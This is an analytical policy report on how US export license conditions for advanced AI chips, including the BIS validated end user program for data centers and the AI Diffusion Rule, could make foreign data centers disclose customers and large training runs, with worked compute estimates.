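# Chip export license conditions as a way to make foreign data centers screen their customers

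## How export controls follow a chip abroad, and which customers cloud screening misses

The United States restricts exports of the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence. Exporters need permission to send these chips to certain countries from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, and BIS can attach conditions to that permission. Since 2024 it has used or proposed such conditions to make data centers outside the United States secure their sites, check who their customers are and report on them. The aim has almost always been to keep computing power from China.

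American companies also rent computers abroad, and BIS could perhaps use export license conditions to make a foreign data center report when one of them trains a very large AI model on its chips. The screening rule that the Commerce Department proposed for cloud companies in January 2024 would leave such training unreported. Whether license conditions could fill that gap depends on how they work and how far they reach.

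### Licenses, exceptions and conditions

BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules on which goods, software and technology need permission to leave the United States or to move between or within foreign countries. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the act covers exports and "certain high-risk activities of U.S. persons".

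An item that is "subject to the EAR" is only one over which the United States claims jurisdiction. Whether a particular shipment needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. Many items that are subject to the EAR can be shipped without one.

BIS grants a license in response to a single application, allowing the exporter to send specific chips to a specific recipient for a specific use. A license exception is a standing permission in the regulations that exporters can use without applying, as long as the shipment meets its terms. BIS can also approve a foreign site or company in advance as a "validated end user", after which exporters may ship to it without a separate license each time.

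This report uses "license condition" broadly, to mean a duty attached to any of these permissions. BIS gave examples in the Federal Register (2024) when it opened the validated end user program to foreign data centers in October 2024. An approved data center might have to adopt physical and digital security measures, shut out people who work for entities or countries of concern, keep the computing power it provides to such customers below a set threshold, or admit US officials for inspections. Conditions can also bind the seller. In a Federal Register rule of January 2026, BIS agreed to consider sales to China of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents case by case, provided that the exporter certifies, among other things, that the recipient has shown sufficient security procedures and that an independent third party in the United States has tested the chips.

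In each case, BIS offers access to chips in exchange for good behavior. It has no general authority over a data center company in another country, but it can set conditions on the chips the company wants. Where chips can be exported without a license, however, the recipient doesn't need permission and so doesn't have to accept any conditions.

### Jurisdiction after the chip has left

A chip stays subject to the EAR after it arrives abroad. Sending it from one foreign country to another in any manner is a reexport under *§ 734.14 Reexport*. Changing its user or its use within the same foreign country is an in-country transfer. For example, if BIS licenses a thousand chips for a cloud company in Abu Dhabi, moving them to Saudi Arabia would be a reexport, and selling them to another company in Abu Dhabi would be an in-country transfer. Either step may need its own permission, even though no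 American takes part.

Under the October 2024 program, an approved data center needs a separate authorization to reexport chips to a third party, and it may move them within its own country only to another site that BIS has approved for the same company.

Many AI chips never pass through the United States. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, and they can go straight from Taiwan to a server factory or data center elsewhere in Asia. The foreign direct product rule brings these chips under US jurisdiction. Under *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an item made abroad is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of certain specified technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that is itself such a product or has a major component that is. Makers of advanced chips depend on American design software and machines, so the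 rule covers nearly every advanced AI chip that a foreign data center would want to buy. Whether the exporter needs a license still depends on the item, destination, user and use. BIS revised its chip rules in November 2026 but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing chips, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

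### Country groups and total processing performance

The EAR sort countries into lettered groups. Group D contains countries of concern, with a number for the kind of concern: D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology, and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo. China is in D:5, and the chip rules usually cover Macau as well. BIS first imposed its controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022. A year later it extended them to destinations in D:1, D:4 and D:5, which added several Gulf states.

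In the October 2023 rules, BIS also required a license for certain uses anywhere in the world if the work was on behalf of a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. This requirement covers a Chinese company's European subsidiary but not an American company renting computers in the same building.

For the chips themselves the EAR use a measure called total processing performance (TPP). It is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, meaning the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip is working on. The multiplication puts a chip that does many coarse calculations on the same footing as one that does fewer fine ones. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for AI training since 2022, performs at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

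989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

The H100 runs about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so multiplying its speed by the bit length gives about the same total processing performance (TPP) in both. TPP can also be added up across chips to measure a whole data center.

### An example: 10^26 operations in 90 days

Suppose an American AI developer wants to train a model with 10^26 operations in 90 days, using chips rented from a foreign operator. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used 10^26 operations as its initial threshold for reporting large training runs. A foreign operator here means a company with both its headquarters and its data center outside the United States.

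No chip works at peak speed throughout a training run, because it spends time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. Assume that each H100 averages 40% of its peak, or about 396 trillion operations per second. Ninety days contain 7.776 million seconds, so one chip completes about 3.08 × 10^21 operations in that time. The number of chips is then

10^26 ÷ (3.08 × 10^21) ≈ 32,500

and at about 15,800 TPP each, they come to roughly 510 million TPP.

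The choice of chip hardly affects the total, because a chip twice as fast has twice the TPP and the developer needs half as many. Training time and arithmetic precision matter more. The developer would need only half the TPP if it could wait 180 days. Training in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilization would also halve the requirement, because each operation would use half as much TPP. The figure of 510 million is therefore a reasonable estimate of the deal's size, but an operator could quote a substantially smaller figure for the same number of operations.

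### Why renting fell outside the rules

The developer in the example wants to use 32,500 chips where they are, without owning them. For many years, BIS did not treat that use as an export by anyone.

The position that selling computing capacity over the internet is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) dates from January 2009. Answering a letter from the previous October, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an advisory opinion, its written view of how the rules apply to a given set of facts (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009). BIS reasoned that a provider of computing capacity does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. If the provider also sent the user controlled software, or manuals that were not public, that would be an export. But the provider did not become an exporter merely because a customer took the results of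 its calculations abroad, and it had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality.

In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS extended this reasoning to online stores whose customers run a program on the seller's server instead of downloading it. A foreign user sends data to a US server and gets processed data back, while the software stays on the server. BIS concluded that this does not export the software and so requires no license, even when the users are foreign governments and the program is encryption software on BIS's restricted list.

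Before November 2026, US export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to chips to customers in places where shipping the chips would have required a license, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Customers could therefore rent the use of chips they could not buy. BIS has since restricted this access for data centers that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The change does not affect American customers.

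Even in 2009, cloud providers were not entirely free of export controls. US persons may not knowingly give direct help to certain missile, chemical and biological weapons work, and BIS held that renting out computers could amount to such help. License Exception APP, a standing permission for computer exports, also barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the exported computers, in person or remotely. BIS said a cloud provider had to comply with that restriction even if it used the computers only for a service outside the EAR, and that the same applied to a license with similar conditions.

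This is an early sign that BIS can govern a rental indirectly. The service may be outside the EAR, but the hardware was exported under terms that can restrict who uses it. BIS did make an exception for systems that spread work over a changing pool of machines, where nobody can tell which user is on which computer. It is doubtful that much of that exception would apply to the example, because a training run of this size occupies tens of thousands of chips for three months, and the operator has to know which chips they are to set them aside.

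### The screening rule proposed in January 2024

The Commerce Department has also tried to regulate cloud companies directly. On January 29, 2024, BIS published a proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), for providers of "infrastructure as a service". These companies rent out processing, storage or networks on which customers run software they choose. The rule rests on emergency powers that presidents have invoked against foreign hackers. It is separate from the EAR and would apply to a cloud company whether or not anyone needed an export license.

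The proposal combined requirements from two executive orders. Executive Order 13984, of January 2021, directed the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities, because hackers could rent American servers, attack from them and leave before investigators caught up with them. Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, added a requirement that providers report foreigners who train large AI models.

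The proposed rule would require each US provider to keep a written customer identification program. BIS compared these programs with the "know your customer" checks used in other industries when it announced the proposal. A provider would collect a foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the internet addresses from which it used the account. The provider would also verify the identity of the customer and any beneficial owner, meaning an individual who owns at least 25% of the customer or exercises substantial control over it. It would have to impose the same program on foreign resellers of its services. The full text, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), would require providers to keep the records for at least two years after an account closes or was last used.

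The training reports would be more specific. A provider that knew of a transaction by or for a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks would have 15 days to report it. "Knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not escape by declining to look. Besides identifying the customer, the report would give:

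- the estimated number of operations in the training run
- its expected start and completion dates
- training practices, including the type of chip
- the safeguards for the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need in order to copy it, and any security breaches in the previous four years

BIS left the exact threshold for a "large" model to later notices, which might set it by the amount of computing used in training.

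The proposal has never taken effect. BIS accepted comments until the end of April 2024, and the law firm Akin Gump, in *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, expected a final rule to follow. AGORA's copy from March 2025 still lists the rule as proposed, not enacted, and there has been no sign since then of a final version or a formal withdrawal. A White House notice on the cyber emergency records that President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, part of the proposal's legal basis, on January 20, 2025, but it lists Executive Order 13984 without any revocation. BIS could therefore still finish the identity checks under the older order, though the training reports would probably need a new legal basis.

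### The customer nobody has to report

Even if BIS had adopted the whole proposal, the training run in the example would not appear in any report, for two independent reasons.

Under BIS's proposed rule, once a cloud provider had exercised reasonable diligence to establish that a customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, the rest of the rule would no longer apply to that account. It would apply again if the account acquired a foreign beneficial owner or if someone resold part of it to a foreigner. The duty to report training would cover only transactions by, for or on behalf of a foreign person, and in all four of BIS's worked examples the model is for a foreign company. BIS also asked for comments on whether providers should have to delete the data they had collected on accounts that turned out to be purely American.

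The rule would also miss some customers because of who their provider is. It would bind US persons that offer cloud infrastructure, including the foreign branches of American companies. BIS left out their foreign subsidiaries after commenters argued that including them would exceed the 2021 order. A foreign reseller would have duties only if it resold an American company's service. The rule would not cover a foreign operator that sells capacity in its own data center, because it is neither a US provider nor a reseller of one.

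| Who provides the computing | Foreign customer | American developer |
|---|---|---|
| US cloud company | Verify identity, report large training runs | Establish that customer and owners are American, then no further duty |
| Foreign reseller of a US cloud service | Same duties, imposed through the US company | Same as above |
| Foreign subsidiary of a US cloud company, selling its own service | None | None |
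| Foreign operator, selling its own service | None | None |

Both omissions were deliberate. The 2021 order concerned foreigners who misuse American servers, and an American who rents a foreign server is nearly the reverse case. Akin Gump reports that some commenters warned that customer identification would give AI developers acting in good faith a reason to move to providers outside the United States. A future rule that made US cloud companies also report American training runs would give American developers the same reason to leave.

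The gap matters for safety rules that apply while a model is still in training. These rules might require a developer to notify the government before a large run, test the model at set points during training, or protect the weights from theft from the first day. Outsiders can examine a model once it is released, but before then, the developer and the company that runs the computers may be the only ones who know it exists. The US government can regulate an American developer directly, wherever the developer's computers are, and require it to report its runs. But when the company running the computers is foreign, the government lacks a second source for checking the developer's reports or discovering unreported runs.

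The operator in the example could be that second source. It has no obligations to the US government as a cloud company, but it needs about 510 million TPP of chips that are subject to the EAR. If its data center is in a country for which those chips require a license, it cannot lawfully get them without BIS's permission.

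## October 2024: advance approval for foreign data centers that disclose their customers

On October 2, 2024, BIS extended its validated end user program to foreign data centers. An operator that wanted this advance approval would have to secure its sites, admit US inspectors, and report to BIS twice a year on its customers and how they used its computers. BIS did not limit these reports to foreign customers, so they would have covered American developers too.

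The original program began in 2007, and by 2024 its members were chip makers, equipment suppliers and a few other manufacturers in China and India. Once the October 2023 chip rules covered exports to the Gulf, data center operators there had the same reason as those companies to want advance approval.

### From application to revocation

An exporter, a reexporter or the operator could apply. The data center could be in any country for which advanced chips required a license, except the D:5 countries. Each approval applied to specific data centers in one country. It covered chips and anything else on the US control list that the data center needed, except military items and items that BIS controls for missile technology or crime control reasons. The operator could use the equipment only at its own facility. For factories in the older program, BIS also accepts sites over which the company has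 "effective control". It left those words out for data centers, so an operator that rented space in someone else's building may not have qualified.

The End-User Review Committee decides whether to approve a data center. The Commerce Department chairs the committee, and the State, Defense and Energy Departments are also members. CustomsMobile's online copy of the regulations, *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, sets out the committee's procedures. Votes to approve must be unanimous, so a single department can block an application, but a department that disagrees with the outcome can take it to a higher committee. Removing an approval takes only a majority. The committee has 30 days to decide once all its members have the complete application, not counting time spent waiting for further information. It can also consider data centers that the US government nominates, though they may decline the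 nomination.

The committee looks at the operator's record of compliance with US export controls, its ability to prevent misuse or diversion of its computing power, and its relationships with American and foreign companies. It also considers the host country's own export controls. If the committee turns down an operator, exporters can still apply for individual licenses to supply it.

BIS wrote in the Federal Register that an applicant's national government would also need to give the Commerce and State Departments assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. This requirement appears in the introduction to the rule but not in the regulation itself. BIS's press release, *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), says only that the program "may include" assurances from the host government. BIS therefore seems to have been able to approve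 an operator without them, but an operator could not count on that.

If the committee agreed, BIS would send the operator a letter listing the items it could receive and the conditions it had to meet. BIS planned to tailor the conditions to each case's national security and foreign policy risks. It suggested security measures, inspections, limits on computing power for customers of concern, and a bar on anyone who works for a party on its Entity List, a list of foreign organizations that face extra license requirements. BIS would then publish the operator's name and locations in the EAR.

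Before the first shipment, the exporter had to obtain a certification signed by someone with the authority to bind the operator. In it, the operator agreed to respect the limits on how it could use the items, keep the required records and let US officials review its compliance on site. Exporters also had to notify the operator in writing of what they shipped under the approval. BIS could review the records periodically, including on site, and could check the information behind the customer reports.

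BIS could revise, suspend or revoke an approval in whole or in part. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), published on September 2, removed Intel Semiconductor (Dalian), Samsung China Semiconductor and SK hynix Semiconductor (China) from the older program's list, effective December 31. BIS gave no reason beyond the committee's decision, and expected about 1,000 additional license applications a year as a result. A company that loses its approval can still receive American technology, but its suppliers must again apply for licenses. The threat of losing approval would matter most to a data center operator that planned to keep buying chips, and much less to one that already had all it wanted.

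### What an applicant had to disclose

Supplement No. 8 to part 748 of the EAR sets out the contents of an application. Every validated end user must describe its ownership, its business, its sites and the items it wants. Under the October 2024 rule, a data center also had to provide:

- a list of current and potential customers, "absent a legal prohibition or other such exceptional circumstances"
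- a technology control plan describing how much computing power the various end uses required
- for a cloud provider, the standard configuration of its cloud and its process for managing tenants' identities and access
- plans for cybersecurity, logging and monitoring, personnel security, and reporting incidents
- the physical and digital security of each site, and the rules for employees' access
- an explanation of its network and service providers
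- its relationships with governments, militaries and organizations on the Entity List or BIS's list of military end users
- a plan to keep Chinese equipment and vendors out of its supply chain

It also had to describe its export control training and justify its need for the controlled items.

Suppose the American developer from the earlier example was negotiating for 32,500 chips when the operator applied. As a potential customer, it would belong on the list, so BIS could learn its name before the chips left the factory. The technology control plan would have to account for about 510 million TPP devoted to training, so BIS could also learn how much computing power the developer wanted, and broadly for what, before the training began. From the process for managing tenants' identities, BIS would see how the operator linked activity on its machines to a customer's account.

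BIS would have known less about later deals. Operators had to tell BIS promptly of any "material or substantive change" relating to their authorization, and a new customer that used most of a data center's capacity might have counted as one. But BIS gave no examples, so an operator could have thought it enough to include the customer in its next regular report.

The exception for legal prohibitions would let an operator withhold its customer list where local law forbade disclosure. BIS did not explain what "other such exceptional circumstances" meant. An ordinary confidentiality agreement probably would not qualify, since any customer could then keep its name off the list by insisting on one.

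### The reports due every six months

Once in the program, an operator would report to BIS by July 15 on the first half of the year and by January 15 on the second half. The clause on these reports, § 748.15(f)(1)(ii), appears in its original form in BIS's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*. Each report had to contain, "as appropriate":

1. the current inventory of eligible items that the operator had received
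2. the dates on which they arrived, and who received them
3. a description of how the operator's computing power was being used
4. a list of current customers "with a description of their utilization"

BIS could have partly checked the operator's inventory figures by comparing them with reports from companies that reexported chips to the data center. Those companies had to report the quantity, value and destination of their shipments twice a year. BIS would have had to rely on the operator for information about customers unless it visited the site and reviewed the records.

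The words "as appropriate" left open how much detail a report needed. BIS wrote in the Federal Register that the authorizations would specify what each report must include. BIS could therefore have used an approval letter to set detailed reporting requirements for a particular operator, or to excuse that operator from parts of the clause.

With six months between reports, the developer's 90-day training run could end before the operator's report was due, which would be too late for anyone to test the model during training. A run that began on July 1 would end on September 28, 109 days before the January 15 deadline. A run that began on April 2 would still end on June 30, 15 days before a report was due.

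The report might not mention the July run, because the operator had to list only its "current" customers and the developer could have left by January. Each report had to cover the whole six-month period, so BIS could reasonably have expected it to include customers who had left during that time. But an operator that read "current" literally could have argued for leaving the developer out.

### Why the wording covered American developers

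Both Supplement No. 8 and the reporting clause refer to "customers" without limiting the term by nationality or headquarters, although BIS had written narrower language in its October 2023 chip rules and its January 2024 cloud proposal. An operator that followed the text would therefore have had to name any American developer that was a customer and describe its use of the computers.

BIS probably wanted customer lists in order to find users tied to foreign adversaries, and would have received the names of American developers as a by-product. It justified the program by the danger that foreign adversaries would use advanced chips to improve their militaries, and the conditions it suggested for excluding or limiting users all dealt with entities or countries of concern. A full list helps because if an operator reported only the customers it found suspicious, BIS would have to trust the operator's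 judgment about the others, including any that were fronts for Chinese companies.

BIS wrote that advanced models could lower the barrier to developing cyberweapons or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a danger that could come from an American model as well as a foreign one. Yet it did not suggest any condition that would require developers to test their models for these capabilities, or require data center operators to check whether developers had done so.

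### What BIS would not have learned

The data center program and the proposed cloud rule would have produced very different information about a large training run:

| | Cloud rule proposed in January 2024 | Data center program of October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | US cloud companies, also for their foreign resellers | Approved foreign data centers |
| American customers | Not in the training reports | On the customer list |
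| What triggers a report | Training of a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks | The calendar |
| Size of the training run | Estimated number of operations | No specific requirement |
| Protection of the model | Safeguards for its weights, and past security breaches | Security of the data center only |
| Deadline | 15 days after the provider knows of the transaction | July 15 and January 15 |

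The data center program had no threshold for training. An operator would have listed a developer using 32,500 chips alongside a customer using eight, and BIS would have had to identify the important customers itself. A developer could not have avoided the list by keeping its training run just under a limit, but the operator would have had no particular reason to ask whether a customer was training a model.

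BIS did not define "utilization" either. In a data center the word often means the share of capacity in use. An operator might therefore report that the developer had occupied 32,500 H100 chips around the clock for 90 days. From the chip's peak speed, BIS could work out a ceiling:

32,500 × 989 trillion × 7.776 million seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10^26 operations

The run in the example would use 40% of this. BIS could tell from the report that a run of that size was possible, but not whether the developer had trained one large model, trained several small ones, or used the chips to run an existing model for the public.

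An operator might instead take "utilization" to mean purpose and write "training of a language model". BIS would then know the kind of work but not necessarily its scale. An approval letter could have required both, along with an estimate of the number of operations, but the regulation did not guarantee that it would.

A developer could also have gone undisclosed if it rented chips through an intermediary. For example, if an American cloud company leased the whole data center and then rented the chips to the developer, the operator's customer would be the cloud company, and the rule did not explicitly require the operator to identify the developer.

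### A voluntary program with narrow reach

Joining the program was voluntary. An operator that didn't want to disclose its customers could have its suppliers apply for individual licenses, which might carry their own conditions, or buy chips that needed no license. The law firm King & Spalding warned in *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway* of a "considerable" application process and strict compliance afterwards. BIS expected only ten applications.

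The program also did not benefit data centers in countries where chips were already available without a license, which in October 2024 included most of Europe and much of Asia and Latin America. Exporters could ship advanced chips to an ordinary Malaysian or Brazilian data center without asking BIS. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) later introduced a license requirement for five countries, including these two, citing the risk of diversion. The program excluded data centers in China and the other D:5 countries. It was meant for the remaining countries, where BIS was willing to allow chip exports but wanted control over where the chips ended up.

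Under § 748.15(h), conditions attached to particular items stop binding an operator in the program once those items no longer require a license for the data center's location. The conditions also end if the items become eligible for a license exception, whose terms then apply. Suppose BIS had approved the operator in the example on condition that it report any run above 10^26 operations on its 32,500 chips. If BIS later dropped the license requirement for that country, the condition would end even for the chips already installed, and even if a training run was under way on them.

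Paragraph (h) does not mention the twice-yearly reports. The regulation itself requires them from operators "who make use of" the authorization, so it is debatable whether that duty would end at the same time. An operator could argue that it was no longer making use of an authorization it didn't need. Either way, BIS could still pursue earlier violations and review records of items shipped while the license requirement applied.

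License requirements can be lifted. Government agencies of the United Arab Emirates have been able to receive advanced chips without a license since July 10, 2026, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations. The change was unrelated to the validated end user program, and it does not cover the agencies' contractors or state-owned companies. But if one of those agencies had been running an approved data center, any conditions attached to its chips would have stopped applying on that date.

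### No data center on the approved list

BIS has apparently never approved a data center under the program. It had promised to identify each approved data center by name and location in the EAR, so an approval should have left a public record in Supplement No. 7 to part 748. BIS added a column to that list for the type of authorization to accommodate the new program. In both the February 2025 version and a May 2026 copy from BIS, every entry is "General", the label for the older program. A data center is unlikely to have been added and removed in between, because the amendment history shows only two amendments after October 2024, and neither left a data center on the list. The first had removed three Chinese semiconductor companies by February 2025, and the second removed the Intel, Samsung and SK hynix entries at the end of 2025.

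BIS could have approved an operator before adding it to the list, because since January 2025 the rules have let a newly approved operator show exporters its letter before BIS publishes the change. An approval might therefore go unlisted for a few weeks or months, but that would hardly explain an empty list after a year and a half, and there has been no sign of an approval since.

One likely reason is that operators had reason to wait, because BIS announced when it opened the program that it was already working on further regulations for it. An operator that applied right away would have had to prepare its security plans and customer list, and perhaps involve its government, under rules that BIS was about to change.

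The first customer reports would have been due on January 15, 2025. That day, BIS revised the program as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, splitting it into two types. The revision kept the customer list for only one type and dropped the description of customers' usage from both.

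## January 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule's security and customer requirements

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country. Until then, a data center in Brazil or Poland could buy such chips without accepting any conditions. Under the rule, its suppliers would need a license or an exception, and both came with conditions.

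BIS published the rule on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it and until January 15, 2026 to meet the main security standards. Shortly before the May deadline, BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The rule is still worth studying because it spells out requirements that the October 2024 program had mostly left to individual approval letters.

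### A worldwide license requirement with exceptions

The license requirement covered any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 that had enough performance for their area. Nvidia's H100, at about 15,800, was well above both thresholds. BIS extended the foreign direct product rule for these chips to all destinations, so it had jurisdiction over a chip made in Taiwan wherever it was shipped.

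An exporter's next steps depended on where the buyer was and where its ultimate parent company was headquartered. Law firms, including Perkins Coie in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, sorted the countries into tiers. The bottom tier consisted of Macau, China and the other D:5 countries, where BIS kept its existing presumption that it would deny a license.

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS chose places whose governments had taken steps to prevent diversion and whose companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. A company in a listed country could receive chips under a new license exception, Artificial Intelligence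 Authorization, but only if it and its ultimate parent were headquartered in listed countries, so an Emirati company's data center in Paris did not qualify.

Before the first shipment, the company that would own the chips had to sign a certificate promising not to pass them to users, or for uses, that US rules prohibit. The owner also had to promise not to transfer the chips to companies from outside the listed countries, and not to rent them to any company located or headquartered outside those countries for training the largest closed models. BIS could authorize exceptions to these promises. The exporter had to send the certificate to BIS if the buyer was to receive chips with a combined TPP of 253 million or more.

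All other countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, fell in the middle tier. A buyer there could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year under an exception for small orders if it bought directly from the exporter and not through a distributor. For anything larger, its suppliers needed a license. BIS would presume approval until the country reached its quota, a total of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, and would deny applications after that. The quota could rise by up to 100% if the country's government gave the United States assurances about protecting the chips.

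The limits are easier to compare as numbers of H100s:

| Limit in the AI Diffusion Rule | Million TPP | H100s, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 | 1,700 |
| Certificate goes to BIS (listed countries) | 253 | 16,000 |
| Approved national operator, per country, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| Country quota, 2025 to 2027 | 790 | 50,000 |
| Approved national operator, per country, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

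The training run in the earlier example needed about 510 million TPP, so serving this one customer would have used about 65% of a middle-tier country's three-year quota. An operator could not easily have reserved part of the quota for later, because BIS required a purchase order with each license application and generally limited licenses to one year. Chips for approved operators did not count toward the country quota, so an operator planning on this scale had a strong reason to seek approval in advance.

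### Controlling the weights of large closed models

BIS also required a license to send abroad the weights of closed AI models (those with unpublished weights) that took 10^26 or more operations to train. This was a new kind of control, and several of the rule's conditions for data centers depended on it.

BIS used the number of training operations as a rough measure of a model's ability. It set the threshold for controlling weights at 10^26 operations because developers already stored the weights of smaller models around the world, so controlling those would have achieved little. Weights can be copied instantly, and BIS reasoned that one theft could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model. It would presume denial of licenses to export weights to companies headquartered outside the listed countries. Companies headquartered in listed countries could receive weights under the new license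 exception, including at middle-tier sites that met the rule's main security standards.

The control on model weights had two large exclusions. Published weights needed no license, whatever the size of the model. The weights of a closed model also needed no license if the model was less capable than the best published one, since a thief would have no reason to steal them. The second exclusion meant that the effective threshold would rise as open models improved. If a developer published a model that matched what others could achieve with 3 × 10^26 operations, the control and every condition that referred to it would stop applying to a closed model trained with 10^26 operations.

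A foreign direct product rule extended the EAR to the weights of models trained abroad. If an American developer trained a model in Norway on H100s, for example, the weights would be subject to the EAR. But BIS would not necessarily learn of them, because the developer could send them to the United States under the license exception, and the certificates that BIS received under that exception covered only chips.

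### Universal and national approval

The AI Diffusion Rule split the validated end user program for data centers into two types of approval. Universal approval let companies build data centers anywhere except the D:5 countries and Macau, but the company or its ultimate parent had to be headquartered in a listed country. National approval was open to companies headquartered anywhere outside the D:5 countries and Macau, but it covered only one country at a time.

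In both cases the owner of the chips had to apply, and BIS now required any separate operator to hold its own approval. The October 2024 rule had left unclear who had to apply when one company owned a data center's chips and another operated them.

A universal operator could place no more than 25% of its total computing power outside the listed countries, and no more than 7% in any single country outside them. An American operator also had to keep at least half in the United States. An operator's total included chips owned by its parent companies and subsidiaries. An American cloud company with the equivalent of one million H100s could therefore have put up to 500,000 abroad, including up to 250,000 in middle-tier countries and up to 70,000 in any one of them, such as India.

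BIS set a ceiling for each national operator in each country, which rose every quarter from 633 million TPP at the start of 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027. It intended the ceilings to stay about 12 months behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models. Even so, the ceilings alone would not have kept large training runs out of the middle tier. Under the earlier example's assumptions, an operator at the first ceiling could have completed about 1.2 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, and one at the last ceiling about 10^27.

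BIS also had more freedom to add conditions for national operators than for universal ones. When it granted a universal approval, it could impose only the standard requirements in the regulations, whereas a national operator "may be subject to other requirements", depending on the risks of its location. BIS could thus have required a national operator to report every large training run by an American customer. To require the same of a universal operator from the start, it would have had to change the regulations. It could, however, set further conditions when a universal operator moved chips into another country.

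BIS aimed to decide on a complete universal application within 30 days. The operator then had to give 180 days' notice before receiving chips at a new data center and 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. For national operators, the standard requirements called for an arrangement between the host government and the United States, and BIS could revoke the approval if either government ended the arrangement. Another clause provided only that the US government "may" seek assurances first, which left some doubt about whether an operator could be approved without its government's help.

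A Census Bureau notice, *New BIS License Types C76*, gave exporters separate codes for declaring goods sent to universal and national operators.

### Security, ownership and staff

Supplement No. 10 to part 748 contained the standard requirements, which applied to both types of operator. The supplement was still in the regulations in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*.

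The cybersecurity standard was close to FedRAMP High, which the US government sets for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. An outside assessor accredited by FedRAMP would have had to confirm every year that the data center complied. Operators would also have had to follow the National Security Agency's advice on securing AI systems, log how customers used the data center's computers, and detect tampering with hardware or software.

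For models above the 10^26 line, the operator had to store the weights on devices that held no other organization's data and limit how fast information could leave through every connection to those devices. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow purpose, such as sending the model questions and receiving its answers. For one terabyte of weights, the restriction would apply to any connection faster than about 63 kilobytes per second. Ordinary home internet connections are faster than that, so the rule would have covered almost any useful link to the model.

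The rule also set physical security requirements. Server rooms could not have windows. The site needed either 24-hour guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. The operator needed a plan against seizure of the chips, a secure chain of custody for shipments, and a way to wipe and dispose of old chips. Companies applying for national approval also had to explain how they could verify that chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how long a signal takes to travel between a chip and a secure server nearby, since a signal from another country would take too long.

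Anyone with unescorted access to the data center had to pass a background check. The operator had to exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a D:5 country, or for an organization on the Entity List. Former employees of other companies from D:5 countries needed extra vetting. This could have seriously constrained staffing in places where many engineers had worked for Chinese technology companies.

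The operator and its affiliates also could not have ties, including joint research, to the military and intelligence users that BIS restricts. They had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from D:5 companies, report most investments by those companies, and follow US limits on investing in Chinese technology as if they were American. An Emirati operator that wanted the chips would have had to accept US rules on its business in third countries.

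### What happened to the customer lists

BIS asked for less information about customers than it had three months earlier. The new reporting clause required operators in general to provide a record of their chips and the dates they received them. National validated end users (NVEUs) also had to provide "a list of current customers."

| | October 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Current and potential customers, in the application | All data centers | National operators only |
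| Current customers, every six months | All data centers | National operators only |
| Description of each customer's use | Required | Dropped |
| Description of how the operator's computing power was used | Required | Dropped |
| Chips received, every six months | Required | Required |
| Account of all advanced chips by site, on February 1 and August 1 | Not required | Required |

In the application, BIS kept the earlier phrase "current and potential customers" and the exception for legal prohibitions, but put "For NVEUs" in front. It did not explain either change. It may have decided that companies from allied countries could screen their own customers, or that American cloud companies, the most likely universal operators, would not hand over their customer lists. The rule shifted the emphasis of reporting from customers to hardware, so BIS would have known where the chips were but less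 about what they were used for.

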